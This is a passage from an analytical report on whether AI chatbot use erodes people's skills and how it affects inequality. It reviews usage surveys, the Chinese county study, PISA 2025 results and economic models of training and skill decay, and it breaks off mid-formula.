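Adults aged 30 to 49 are the most likely to use AI chatbots daily. Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* reports that 34 per cent of them do, compared with 31 per cent of adults under 30, 19 per cent of those aged 50 to 64, and 7 per cent of older people. Many daily users therefore learned to write and calculate long before chatbots existed, so they risk losing these skills rather than failing to learn them. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people over 35 send a growing share of ChatGPT messages in almost every country. In France and Czechia, their share rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year.

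Pew found that American men and women are now about equally likely to use chatbots, though men were 11 points ahead two years earlier. Men are still more likely to use them every day (27 per cent, compared with 20 per cent of women). But OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) found that people with typically feminine names accounted for more than half of use on its consumer plans. The two findings are compatible, because Pew counted Americans using any chatbot, while OpenAI guessed the sex of ChatGPT users from their names and left out accounts run by employers and schools.

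In the Chinese county that Strömberg and colleagues studied, 82 per cent of boys and 80 per cent of girls had taken up AI. Boys' monthly exam marks fell by 21.6 per cent and girls' by 18.4 per cent. This difference of 3.2 percentage points seems to be mainly due to boys using AI for more hours, which explains 2.7 points by the researchers' estimate. That estimate relies on pupils' own reports of their hours.

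More than a billion people now use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI. In the second quarter of 2026, use per head grew fastest in parts of Latin America, Oceania and Africa. Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica climbed furthest in the rankings, but these figures don't show how far they remain behind the leading countries.

National wealth also doesn't reliably predict how many young people use AI. The Chinese county is far poorer than the United States, yet a larger share of its pupils had used AI by June 2025 than Pew found among American teenagers that autumn. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough. Regular use is much less common. In PISA 2025, an international study of 15-year-olds, about one in five students in OECD countries reported using AI for schoolwork almost daily, according to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*.

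### Family background in the Chinese county

Adoption in the county was lowest in the poorest families and highest in the middle of the income range. Compared with pupils whose families had less than 200 yuan a month (about $28), those whose families had 5,000 to 10,000 yuan were 11 percentage points more likely to take up AI, and those whose families had more than 30,000 yuan were 7 points more likely. Pupils whose parents did knowledge-intensive work were 4 points more likely to use it than other pupils.

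AI uptake varied less with earlier exam marks than with family income. Compared with the bottom third of pupils by marks, the middle third were 3 percentage points less likely to take up AI, and the top third were 3 percentage points more likely. Among pupils who took it up, those in the top third started two or three months earlier than those in the bottom third.

These gaps are all small compared with the overall rate of 80 per cent. AI users are about 15 per cent more common in middle-income families than in the poorest, a gap of 11 percentage points. In the United States, they are about 60 per cent more common among higher-income adults than lower-income ones. If each user in the poorest families lost only 15 per cent more skill than each user in middle-income families, the average loss per pupil would be about the same in both groups. The true gap may be somewhat wider, because the survey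 missed about a tenth of the county's pupils, most of them in remote rural areas.

Once nearly everyone uses AI, differences in who has it matter less than differences in what people do with it.

### Asking for information and handing over work

OpenAI's researchers and the Harvard economist David Deming studied how adults use ChatGPT in a sample of 1.5 million conversations (OpenAI, *How people are using ChatGPT*). *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, reports that educated people in highly paid professional jobs were more likely to use it for work. About 37 per cent of messages from users without a bachelor's degree were work-related, compared with 48 per cent from those with graduate education, according to eDiscovery Today's summary of the study, *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025).

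The researchers also separated "asking", in which people seek information or clarification, from "doing", in which ChatGPT produces something for them. Educated people were slightly more likely than others to ask, even though they use ChatGPT more for work, where doing is more than twice as common as elsewhere, according to OpenAI's newer figures.

Neither category shows whether people skipped useful practice. A pupil who asks why a river floods and copies the reply into a geography worksheet is counted as "asking" but has let the AI do the work.

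### Students who are confident with technology

In Liu and colleagues' fractions experiment, some adults took answers and others took hints. Two studies of university students offer some clues about how such people differ. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities. The students rated how much they trusted AI and used it in coursework. They also rated how often they reflected on their own understanding, how much they wanted to know why things work, and how far they questioned evidence.

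Students who used AI one standard deviation (SD) more reported, on average, 0.66 SD less reflection, 0.41 SD less critical thinking and 0.21 SD less desire to understand. Students who trusted AI more also used it more.

Students who enjoyed technology for its own sake, were comfortable with risk, or were confident with computers tended to use AI more, and heavier use was in turn associated with less engagement. Choudhuri and colleagues had expected such students to fare better, because science and engineering courses tend to prize these traits. Experience did not seem to protect students either, since the link between AI use and disengagement was not detectably weaker among those in their later years of study or those who had used AI more before.

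Choudhuri and colleagues call the confident students "particularly susceptible" to disengaging, but their analysis doesn't test whether a given amount of AI use harms these students more than others. It traces a path from each trait to AI use, and from AI use to engagement. The first path shows that confident students use more AI.

Choudhuri and colleagues also acknowledge that a single survey can't establish cause, since students who never much liked working things out may be the ones who turn to AI. They did not test the students' skills.

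Some of the numbers are also inconsistent. In a model like this one, the effect of confidence on reflection through AI use should equal the link from confidence to use multiplied by the link from use to reflection. The first is at most about 0.14 and the second is −0.66, so the effect should be no stronger than about −0.09, but Choudhuri and colleagues report −0.17. The general pattern is therefore more trustworthy than the sizes of the effects.

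### Students from higher-ranked universities

In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026) observed how students used AI instead of asking them about it. They recruited 318 university students in China to learn game theory or Python programming in a single session of about two hours. Two-thirds, chosen at random, could use a GPT chatbot while they studied, did an assignment and reviewed. Everyone then took a 20-minute exam without the chatbot.

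Yi and colleagues read the chat records from the assignment and sorted the students with AI by what they mostly did.

| Main behaviour during the assignment | Game theory | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Did not use the chatbot | 33 | 5 |
| Took its answers with little thought of their own | 47 | 28 |
| Tried the problem first, then asked | 47 | 16 |
| Checked or questioned its answers | 7 | 5 |
| Found and corrected its mistakes | 24 | 0 |

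About half of the Python students mostly took answers from the chatbot, compared with 30 per cent of the game-theory students. The chatbot was almost always right about Python, so students had little to correct and perhaps little reason to doubt it. The bonus may also have encouraged copying, because it rewarded speed as well as accuracy.

Students in the last three rows, whose behaviour Yi and colleagues call "proactive and critical", did better in the exam than those who took answers or ignored the chatbot. This behaviour was more common among students from higher-ranked universities and those who did well on a quiz of background knowledge. In game theory, moving up one of three university tiers was associated with a 17-percentage-point higher chance of behaving this way, and moving up one of three levels of prior knowledge with a 16-point higher chance. The Python results pointed in the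 same direction but were less certain.

This evidence about which students let AI think for them is weaker than it appears, because Yi and colleagues put students who ignored the chatbot in the same "limited engagement" group as those who copied from it. Students from lower-ranked universities may have copied more, or they may have ignored the chatbot more often.

The title also overstates the results. In game theory, these behaviours accounted for 14 to 19 per cent of the exam advantage associated with university rank or prior knowledge among students with AI. In Python, they accounted for 31 to 32 per cent, which still leaves most of the advantage unexplained.

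Much of that advantage would have existed without AI. In game theory, students with AI scored about 1.8 points higher for each step up in university rank. Yi and colleagues' comparison with the control group implies a figure of about 1.6 for students without AI. In Python, the figures were about 2.2 with AI and 1.1 without, a large difference if real. But only 27 Python students worked without AI, and none of the differences between the groups was statistically significant.

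University rank is also a doubtful measure of family advantage. Chinese universities admit students on the college entrance exam alone, so rank mostly reflects earlier attainment. The study is best read as modest evidence that well-prepared students use AI more actively, and it leaves open whether students from richer families do too.

### Two predictions about advantaged people

One prediction is that advantaged people will lose more skill than others because they use AI more. This would require them to remain the heavier users, to use AI for work that exercises skills worth keeping, and to lose nearly as much skill per user as other people do. Among American adults, advantaged people do use AI more, and professionals use ChatGPT for a lot of writing and analysis. But researchers don't seem to have measured how skill loss per user varies with income among adults.

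The opposite prediction is that advantaged people will lose less skill because they have the supervision, teaching and motivation to use AI well. This would be true only if those advantages change how people use AI, and if guided use protects skill enough to outweigh the effect of any extra use. The experiments on learning reasonably support the idea that guided use is safer than outsourcing the work to AI.

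There is less evidence that family advantages lead to guided use. In Pew's survey, 56 per cent of parents in the highest income band had talked to their teenager about chatbots, compared with 43 per cent in the lowest. The OECD found that advantaged students more often report learning at school how to judge the quality of information from AI. Neither finding shows that these teenagers copy less. The results from Choudhuri and colleagues also suggest that knowing a lot about technology is not enough to ensure guided use. In the Chinese county, the pupils who outsourced their homework had started with similar marks to those who didn't.

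For school pupils, the usage data support the prediction that disadvantaged people lose more. Poorer American teenagers are more likely to rely on chatbots for most of their schoolwork, so they would lose more even if AI did the same damage to every heavy user. Any extra help that richer pupils get at home or at school would widen the difference. In the Chinese county, the poorest pupils are slightly less exposed, but the difference is too small to protect them much.

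For adults, the data support the prediction that advantaged people lose more cognitive skill overall, but only because they use AI more. That conclusion could easily change if less advantaged users lose more skill per person.

### Adults outside classrooms and offices

There is least data on adults who neither study nor work at a desk. Pew found that 38 per cent of employed Americans use chatbots for tasks at work. According to eDiscovery Today's summary, about 40 per cent of ChatGPT messages from users in non-professional jobs are about work, compared with 57 per cent for people in computer-related jobs. The message figures cover only people who already use ChatGPT, so they don't show how many drivers, cleaners or care workers use it, or what those workers would otherwise have written or worked out for themselves.

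Such workers who use AI might each lose more skill than professionals who use it. A lawyer who has AI draft half of a day's letters still writes the other half. A warehouse worker who writes one careful e-mail a week could lose almost all of their writing practice by having a chatbot write it. This is plausible because, in Hanushek and colleagues' German data, people who seldom used their reading and arithmetic skills began to lose them in their mid-thirties.

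The workers whom researchers have tested without AI were mostly software developers, doctors, lawyers and customer-support agents. Nobody seems to have tested whether other adults lose skills by using AI. Such a test could use everyday tasks like those in the German survey, such as reading an official letter or working out a household budget.

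## Whether stronger or weaker students lose more

A group's average loss of skill is the share of its members who use AI multiplied by the average loss per user:

group loss = share who use AI × loss per user.

Strömberg and colleagues estimated the loss per user separately for Chinese pupils who started with higher and lower marks, but not for those from richer and poorer families. The international PISA tests record family background, but their results can't be used to isolate the effect of AI on anyone's score.

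### Losses by earlier marks, age and sex

The table combines Strömberg and colleagues' estimates of the loss on monthly exams after roughly six months or more of AI use with the share of each group that had started using AI. The shares in the first four rows are rough estimates based on their figures.

| | Took up AI | Loss per user | Group loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top third by earlier marks | 81% | 24% | 19% |
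| Bottom third by earlier marks | 78% | 16% | 12% |
| Lower secondary | 80% | 24% | 19% |
| Upper secondary | 80% | 17% | 14% |
| Boys | 82% | 22% | 18% |
| Girls | 80% | 18% | 15% |

The groups took up AI at similar rates, so nearly all the differences in group loss come from the loss per user. If the top and bottom thirds had used AI at the same rate, the gap between their group losses would have been only about a tenth smaller.

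The last column assumes that every user has had AI for at least six months. Many had started more recently, so the estimated fall across the whole county in June 2025 was about 10 per cent rather than 16.

The strongest pupils lost 50% more than the weakest. This comparison covers only 8,466 of the 26,811 pupils, those in the last year of lower or upper secondary school, because only they had marks going back to September 2022.

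Upper secondary pupils lost less than younger pupils, even though their schools select by exam and they should therefore be stronger than average for their age. This doesn't fit a simple rule that stronger pupils lose more. Teachers told the researchers that older pupils had more supervised work and made more limited use of AI. If that is the reason, close supervision can matter more than ability.

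The results by sex don't fit the rule either. Boys lost more than girls, even though girls already did better in these exams. AI therefore widened the gap between boys and girls while narrowing the gap between high and low scorers.

### Losses relative to each pupil's own starting mark

The percentages in the table are all shares of the same number, the average mark of pupils not using AI. If that average is 100, a pupil in the top third who used AI lost 24 marks and one in the bottom third lost 16, but the top third also had more marks to lose.

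Strömberg and colleagues don't give each third's average starting mark, but we can estimate it from their other figures. In September 2022, when hardly anyone used AI, pupils' marks had a standard deviation (SD) of about 11. If the marks followed a bell curve, the top third averaged about 1.1 SD above the mean and the bottom third about 1.1 SD below it.

| | Starting mark | Mark after taking up AI | Marks lost | Loss as a share of starting mark |
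|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top third | 112 | 88 | 24 | 21% |
| Bottom third | 88 | 72 | 16 | 18% |

Measured this way, the difference between the top and bottom thirds shrinks from 8 percentage points to 3. On these figures, the average top-third pupil who started using AI ended up with about the same mark as a bottom-third pupil who never used it.

The exact difference depends on how widely the marks were spread. The researchers' headline loss of 1.4 SD implies an SD of about 14, which would put the top and bottom thirds at 115 and 85 and cut the difference to 2 points. But that SD covers months when pupils were already using AI, and the fall in users' marks had widened the spread. Measured against the SD from before pupils took up AI, the average loss would be about 1.8 SD, which is even harder to believe than 1.4.

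Luck has the opposite effect. Some pupils were in the top third only because of a good month in September 2022, so the group's usual level was probably closer to the average. If the usual levels of the top and bottom thirds were 108 and 92, they lost 22 and 17 per cent, a difference of 5 percentage points. The top third still lost more in every version of the calculation, but by much less than the difference between 24 and 16.

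### Why strong pupils might have more to lose

The simplest explanation is that homework teaches strong pupils more. A pupil who followed the lesson can learn a lot from an hour of exercises, while one who was lost may get them wrong, so the first pupil loses more by skipping them. If outsourcing reduced every pupil's learning by about a fifth, the strongest would lose the most marks but roughly the same proportion as the others, which is close to what the second table shows. Exam scores may also have a floor, because even pupils who learned very little pick up some marks from easy questions and guesses.

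Some strong pupils may also hand more of their work to AI. Strömberg and colleagues found that the AI users who finished their homework fastest and those who finished slowest had both begun with above-average marks. A pupil who finds routine exercises easy may see little point in doing them and not realise how much the exercises help. The researchers attribute most of boys' extra loss to their longer hours of use, but don't calculate how much hours of use explain the top third's. Strong pupils took up AI a few months earlier, but that can't explain their larger losses on monthly exams, because the estimates compare pupils after similar periods of use.

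There were reasons to expect the opposite, that weaker students would lose more. In the study by Yi and colleagues, better-prepared university students were more likely to try problems themselves and question the chatbot's answers. In Contractor and Reyes's model, students outsource work when AI does it well compared with them, so weaker students should be the most tempted. But at school, even a very good pupil may hand over homework that carries little credit and takes most of a weekend.

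The entrance exam results support the Chinese pattern less consistently. Among pupils who had used AI for at least two years, the top third lost 18 per cent and the bottom third lost 11 per cent. These numbers don't fit the researchers' overall estimates for two-year users, which were 18 per cent on the college entrance exam and 24 per cent on the high-school one. An average can't be higher than all of its parts, so the breakdown must cover different pupils or use a different calculation.

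In a separate analysis of everyone who had taken up AI, however recently, the top third lost about 7 per cent on the high-school entrance exam and the bottom third about 4.5 per cent. The top third had started earlier, which could explain some of the difference. On the college entrance exam, both groups lost about 5.5 per cent, perhaps because even the bottom third had done well enough to get into upper secondary school. The evidence that strong pupils lose more therefore comes mainly from the monthly exams, which teachers set and mark themselves.

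Other results are mixed. In Yi and colleagues' experiment, AI made no clear difference to the gap between students from higher- and lower-ranked universities. Senior staff gained most among the patent lawyers and beginners gained most in customer support, but these were workers doing their jobs, not students handing their homework to AI. Most of the learning experiments had no more than a few hundred participants, too few to detect a modest difference between strong and weak students.

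Strömberg and colleagues note that their result narrows the gap between strong and weak students, as studies of AI at work often find among workers, but for a different reason. In the workplace studies, weaker workers caught up while they had the tool. In the Chinese county, all three groups of AI users did worse, and the strongest students fell furthest.

### Family background and test scores in PISA 2025

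PISA is the best source for comparing pupils by family background. In 2025, more than 760,000 15-year-olds in 91 countries and economies took its science, reading and mathematics tests. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* compares the most advantaged quarter of pupils in each country with the least advantaged quarter, using an index of their families' economic, social and cultural status. The table shows the average change in scores in OECD countries since 2022. About 20 points correspond to a year of learning at this age.

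| | Disadvantaged quarter | Advantaged quarter | Gap in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | −4 | −20 | 77 |
| Mathematics | no clear change | −14 | 83 |
| Science | no clear change | −8 | 85 |

Advantaged pupils lost about a year's worth of reading progress between 2022 and 2025, which Schleicher (2026), in *PISA 2025*, the OECD's commentary on the results, calls a new phenomenon. The commentary puts the reading gap between advantaged and disadvantaged pupils at 88 points in 2018. The gap must have been about 94 points in 2022, since it then shrank by 17 points to about 77 in 2025. It therefore grew slightly before chatbots became common and narrowed sharply as they spread.

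That timing is the best reason to suspect AI, especially as the OECD found that frequent users tend to come from more advantaged families. But the pandemic could also explain the timing. If school closures harmed disadvantaged pupils more, the gap in 2022 would have been unusually wide. Some of the later narrowing might then be a return to normal, and a general decline in reading might have partly hidden the disadvantaged pupils' recovery.

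By contrast, the gap between high-scoring pupils (at the 90th percentile) and low-scoring ones (at the 10th) grew by about 3 points in reading, 3 in science and 8 in mathematics. In all three subjects, the gap is now the largest PISA has recorded. The share of pupils who score below the basic level in all three rose from 16 to 20 per cent, according to the OECD. Schleicher gives higher figures, 25 and 29 per cent, because he also counts 15-year-olds whom PISA doesn't cover, such as those who have left school.

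Pupils below the basic level struggle to understand a simple text or work out how the price of something depends on the quantity. They come disproportionately from disadvantaged families. In science, 37 per cent of disadvantaged pupils are below that level, compared with 12 per cent of advantaged ones.

The gap between social groups narrowed while the gap between high and low scorers widened. Both can happen at once because each social group contains strong and weak pupils. The four pupils below are invented, but the average changes in each group match the real changes in reading.

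| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Advantaged, strong | 560 | 560 |
| Advantaged, weak | 480 | 440 |
| Disadvantaged, strong | 500 | 500 |
| Disadvantaged, weak | 420 | 412 |

The advantaged pupils' average score falls by 20 points and the disadvantaged pupils' by 4, so the gap between the averages shrinks from 60 to 44. But the gap between the highest and lowest scores grows from 140 to 148. In this example, the weaker pupils in both groups fell behind, and the one from the better-off family fell furthest. In the real results, high scorers also did worse in reading and mathematics, though by a little less than low scorers. Family background accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation in reading scores among pupils in the same country, so most of the variation is between pupils of similar background.

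PISA tests different pupils each time, so its results by score can't show which pupils' skills fell. A strong pupil whose skills collapsed would appear in the 2025 results as an average or weak one and help to widen the gap at the bottom. The results may therefore be compatible with those from the Chinese county, where the strongest lost most, even though they appear to conflict.

### AI use and science scores

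PISA 2025 also asked pupils how often they used AI for particular kinds of schoolwork. According to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026), pupils who never or almost never used it to draft writing assignments averaged 509 points in science, while those who did so every day or almost every day averaged 481. This 28-point gap is adjusted for differences in family background.

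The OECD found that students who don't use AI tend to be more disadvantaged, which would normally lower their scores, so family background can't explain why they score higher. Earlier attainment might explain it. Schleicher suggests that struggling pupils may be more likely to rely on AI, and adjusting for family background doesn't correct for that.

The scores of occasional users give good reason to doubt that AI caused most of the gap. For both summarising texts and researching new topics, pupils who used AI between once a month and twice a week scored higher than those who used it once or twice a year, but both groups scored lower than pupils who never used it. Using AI once or twice a year can't have set pupils back several months in science, so the non-users must differ from other pupils in some way unrelated to AI. In the Chinese county, by contrast, losses grew with reported hours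 of use.

The purpose of use also matters. Pupils who used AI about once a week "to help me learn" did as well as those who never used it for that, while daily and occasional users did worse. This fits the idea that guided use is safer, but "help me learn", like "help" in Pew's survey, could include copying answers. Weekly users also reported relatively high motivation to learn, which may be why they did well.

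The pattern varies from place to place. In Canada and New Zealand, pupils who drafted with AI at least weekly scored 29 and 36 points lower than others, while in Thailand and Macao they scored 24 and 21 points higher. Schleicher doesn't explain the difference. The keenest pupils may have taken up AI first in some places and the least keen in others.

Schools might be able to help by teaching pupils to question what AI tells them. About six in ten pupils in OECD countries said their lessons had required them to judge the quality of AI-generated information, and advantaged pupils were more likely to say so. Among pupils who had such lessons, those who used AI to help them learn at least weekly scored slightly higher than those who used it less often or not at all. The OECD warns of a growing "AI divide" if disadvantaged pupils continue to miss out.

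The concern is reasonable, but there is little evidence yet that these lessons raise scores. The OECD reports in a note to its analysis that, on average, pupils who had them did no better in science after it accounted for the social background of pupils and schools. Lessons in judging online information in general were associated with higher scores. Advantaged pupils' greater access to AI lessons therefore doesn't show that they are better protected from losing skills.

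### Whether AI could have caused the decline

Average scores in OECD countries began falling well before chatbots existed, after peaking in 2009 for science and 2012 for reading. Reading scores fell by about 3 points between 2015 and 2018, 11 between 2018 and 2022, and 14 between 2022 and 2025. The decline has sped up since chatbots appeared, but it was already speeding up before then.

Schleicher also compares PISA with PIRLS, a reading test that children take at about nine or ten. His example is children who took PIRLS in 2016 and were old enough for PISA in 2022. Most of the falls among 15-year-olds had already appeared in PIRLS scores, so at least part of the problem probably began in primary school. This comparison is better evidence about the earlier decline than about the most recent one, which AI could still have made worse.

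The OECD's explanation for the fall in reading includes weaker attention, more disruption in class, less reading for pleasure, more absence from school and the after-effects of the pandemic, but doesn't mention chatbots. Pupils increasingly gave quick, wrong answers, and their performance fell most in the later parts of the test. This resembles the loss of persistence that Liu and colleagues think follows from using AI, but it could also come from years of scrolling through short posts. Pupils also said they had tried less hard than their predecessors did in 2022 and 2018. PISA results don't affect anyone's grades, so some of the fall may reflect reduced effort rather than weaker skills.

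A fall in homework time does fit the idea that AI is replacing practice. Pupils in OECD countries reported about 1.4 hours of homework a day, 11 per cent less than in 2022, according to the OECD. In the Chinese county, pupils who took up AI cut their time on each assignment by almost a third. But schools may also have set less homework, and PISA didn't record whether the pupils who cut their hours were the ones using AI.

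The group-loss formula gives a rough check on how much AI could explain. For tasks such as drafting and summarising, non-users scored about 20 points higher in science than users. Suppose AI caused that entire difference and half of all pupils used it in this way. The average science score would have fallen by about

0.5 × 20 = 10 points

since 2022, when hardly any pupils had a chatbot. In fact it did not change significantly. Something else could have raised science scores by the same amount, but it is more likely that most of the 20-point difference reflects which pupils use AI. Science is also a subject in which AI users in the Chinese county lost a great deal, so a large effect of AI should have been visible there.

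By the same formula, it is unlikely that advantaged pupils fell further in reading simply because more of them used AI. They lost 16 points more than disadvantaged pupils. If AI cost every user 20 points, the share of users would have to be 80 percentage points higher among advantaged pupils to explain that difference. No survey suggests a gap in use close to that, and in the Chinese county the widest gap between income groups was 11 percentage points. AI could explain the full 16-point difference only if advantaged users each lost far more than disadvantaged ones.

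PISA would be most useful for helping to establish whether they did. The OECD's analysis takes account of family background when it compares users with non-users, but it doesn't report whether the difference is larger among advantaged or disadvantaged pupils. Researchers could make that comparison, because PISA recorded background, AI use and test scores for the same pupils. It wouldn't prove that AI was the cause, since PISA has no earlier scores for these pupils, but a difference confined to one group would help researchers decide which pupils to study further.

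### When a gap narrows from the top

Disadvantaged pupils in OECD countries read slightly worse in 2025 than in 2022, even though the gap between them and their better-off classmates narrowed. A gap that narrows because pupils at the top lose ground does not help those at the bottom. The OECD makes the same point and adds that a fair school system also has to give poorer pupils the chance to do well.

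A bigger reduction in the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged pupils doesn't always mean more progress. In science, the gap shrank by 20 points in Sweden because advantaged pupils' scores fell by 21 points while disadvantaged pupils' scores stayed about the same. It shrank by 12 points in the United Kingdom, where disadvantaged pupils gained 13 points and advantaged pupils held steady.

The same caution applies to the Chinese county. On the estimates above, AI would cut the gap between the top and bottom thirds from 24 marks to 16, but pupils in the bottom third would also know less than before, with their marks falling from 88 to 72.

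## How skill loss could widen or narrow economic inequality

Pupils who learn less because of AI won't necessarily earn less as adults, since AI may do the work that requires the knowledge they missed. Whether people who lose skills also lose income depends on how much unassisted skill is still worth and on who receives the gains from AI. Economists have little direct evidence on either point, so they have relied mostly on formal models and on experiments that measure how people perform with AI.

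### Whether a lost skill still matters

By late 2026, the best AI systems can write, program and solve mathematical problems better than most people who do so for a living, and they often carry out long tasks from start to finish. They are cheap and almost always available. If they stay that way, someone who can no longer do such work alone may have lost no more than an accountant who can't add long columns by hand. A withdrawal test would then measure performance in a situation that hardly ever arises. In *Equalizer or amplifier?*, Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues (2025) argue that employers care how productive people are with AI, so schools should learn to rank students by their work with AI rather than without it.

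This is a good argument for letting many skills fade, and it gets stronger as AI improves. But a skill becomes worthless only when AI alone does as well as AI working with a skilled person, which is harder than outperforming that person. Bigoni and colleagues themselves write that employers ideally want people who know when to question AI's advice.

In an example with invented numbers, AI makes an error in 5 per cent of tasks, and each uncaught error costs 1,000. One worker catches 80 per cent of the errors and another catches 40 per cent.

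| | Errors that get through, per 100 tasks | Average cost per task | Saved per task by checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 5 | 50 | – |
| Worker who catches 40% | 3 | 30 | 20 |
| Worker who catches 80% | 1 | 10 | 40 |

Over 1,000 tasks a year, the better checker saves the employer 20,000 more than the other, even if the AI does the tasks better than either could.

Checking also takes time. If that time costs 15 a task, both workers are worth employing at first. When the AI's error rate falls to 3 per cent, the better checker saves 24 a task and the other saves 12, so only the better checker is still worth employing. Below about 1.9 per cent, neither is worth employing. Better AI can therefore widen the gap between the two workers before it makes both workers' checking skills worthless. This happens later if errors are more expensive. If an error costs 10,000, the better checker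 is worth employing until the error rate falls below about 0.2 per cent.

The example assumes that people who are good at a task are also good at catching the mistakes AI makes in it. This is plausible, since the developers who used AI in Shen and Tamkin's experiment trailed those who didn't by the most on questions about finding errors. But a second AI system may catch mistakes more cheaply than a person can, and the mistakes that remain as AI improves will probably be harder for people to spot.

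Skill also helps people decide what to ask for. A café owner whose sales are falling because of the café's prices might ask AI for better advertisements, which wouldn't fix the problem even if they were excellent. The economist Luis Rayo argues in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) that people who learn fundamental principles from different disciplines can better direct AI and judge its output. AI may erode this advantage too, because it can ask the owner about prices. The advantage will probably last longest where the right choice depends on what the person wants.

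AI outages are a weaker reason for everyone to keep a skill. Most office work can wait an hour, and the call-centre agents whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied coped well without their assistant. Pilots in flight can't wait, and some outages might last for weeks. Organisations that face those risks need some staff who can work unaided, but usually don't need every employee to be able to.

Bargaining power affects inequality more than skill itself does. If AI produces most of an employee's output, the employer can replace them with anyone who has the same AI. The employee also has little choice if the AI's supplier raises the price. Someone who makes the AI's work noticeably better can ask for higher pay, but a rare skill brings no bargaining power if it no longer improves the result.

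Understanding can be valuable apart from any effect on income, and income figures would not show the loss of that value. For example, a patient who can't follow an explanation of two treatments has to trust a recommendation instead of choosing between them.

### When AI help replaces practice

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models what happens to a workforce when AI reduces the effort people make. In the model, output depends on effort, skill and AI help. Workers put in effort only until more of it isn't worth the trouble, so better AI makes them try less. Trying harder also makes them more likely to move up a skill level, and they can drop back at any time by forgetting. They consider only the current task, not how using AI will affect their future skill.

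An invented version with two levels of skill shows the mechanism. Beginners stop trying once their effort and the AI's help add up to 10 units of output. Skilled workers produce 40 units with hardly any effort, plus whatever the AI adds. Each month, a skilled worker has a 10 per cent chance of dropping back to beginner. The long-run share of skilled workers is then

chance of gaining the skill ÷ (chance of gaining it + chance of losing it).

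| AI help | Beginner's effort | Beginner's monthly chance of becoming skilled | Skilled in the long run | Output of a beginner / skilled worker | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 11% | 52% | 10 / 40 | 26 |
| 5 | 5 | 6% | 38% | 10 / 45 | 23 |
| 10 | 0 | 1% | 9% | 10 / 50 | 14 |

Workers at each skill level produce at least as much with AI as without it, but average output falls by almost half because far fewer workers are skilled.

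Aouad and colleagues prove that in their model, more help from a reliable AI shifts the whole long-run distribution of skill downwards. Output falls only if skills fade quickly and the lost effort harms learning more than the AI raises output. They therefore expect the problem with advanced or newly learned skills, such as using a new programming package, rather than with foundational skills that people seldom forget.

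If AI keeps improving, output recovers. In the invented example, once the AI adds more than about 22 units, average output is higher than it was without AI, even though only 9 per cent of workers are skilled. People who say lost skills won't matter have this situation in mind.

A general loss of skill can leave workers fairly equal if almost all of them end up as beginners. Skill gaps can open up when the AI sometimes fails and some workers are better than others at noticing. Aouad and colleagues cite research in which workers with more experience in a field judged an algorithm's output more accurately. In their model, these workers can end up making more effort and building their skills further, while less skilled workers trust the AI and stop learning. The workforce can then split into a skilled group and an unskilled one, with few people in between.

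Unreliable AI can also lower output without any loss of skill. Suppose success at a task is worth 100, and a worker can always succeed alone with effort equivalent to 10. The worker can't tell in advance whether the AI will fail. If the AI works 89 per cent of the time, relying on it loses 11 on average, more than the effort it saves, so the worker does the task alone. If it works 91 per cent of the time, relying on it loses only 9, so the worker uses it and the success rate drops from 100 to 91 per cent.

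The main reason to doubt this model's more pessimistic results is that people in it learn only through effort. Lira and colleagues' participants wrote better cover letters after reading an AI's example, with very little effort. Skills could rise where AI teaches people as well as helping them.

### Easier content for less able readers

In *Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Inequality*, Puri and Veldkamp (2025) study AI that decides what people see, such as items in a news feed, rather than chatbots that do people's work. They assume that the ability to handle complex information grows with exercise, and that companies use AI to work out each customer's ability and then choose the content that the customer is most likely to accept.

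Without AI, a company has to show everyone the same content, but AI lets it give simpler content to less able customers and harder content to more able ones. Suppose two readers have abilities of 40 and 80, and each year a reader's ability becomes 90% of its previous level plus 10% of the difficulty of what they read.

| | Difficulty of content | Ability a year later | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same content for both | 60 and 60 | 42 and 78 | 36 |
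| Content matched by AI | 38 and 78 | 39.8 and 79.8 | 40 |

Puri and Veldkamp compare AI with shared content, and the gap is wider with AI. In these invented numbers, AI leaves the gap no wider than it was at the start, but it keeps the weaker reader from catching up.

The company can't measure ability perfectly, and content that is too hard puts people off more than content that is too easy, so it matches both readers with content that is slightly too easy. Over many years, this lowers the ability of both. Puri and Veldkamp predict that the gap will first widen, then eventually close as everyone falls to the same low level.

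Their evidence is thin, as they acknowledge. They measured how much the reading difficulty of Facebook posts varied within each month on one page run by Democrats and one run by Republicans, and found that the variation grew over the years. Many things besides targeting could explain that. They also point to falling adult literacy in most countries the OECD tests, but most of that fall came before chatbots.

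The comparison with a muscle is doubtful too. It rests largely on studies of crosswords and computerised brain training, and Cash and colleagues conclude that such training improves little beyond the exercises themselves. The comparison is more plausible for a learned skill, such as following a long argument. But readers get most of their practice from school and work, where a company's targeting has less influence.

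### Junior work as payment for training

In many professions, the dull work that beginners do covers the cost of training them. A law firm can bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract review, according to Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*. Without that income, firms don't want to pay for general training, because a rival can hire the person as soon as it ends. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses the income and its reason to take on the beginner.

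*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models this bargain, assuming that the apprentice can't afford to pay for training and can't credibly promise to pay later. AI then has two opposing effects. Beginners must know more to add value beyond what AI does alone, but fully trained people can produce more with AI. According to Kellogg Insight, junior lawyers who start on harder work also finish their training sooner, which leaves the partners less time to profit from them.

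Garicano and Rayo's result depends on one ratio:

value of a fully trained person working with AI ÷ value of what AI produces alone.

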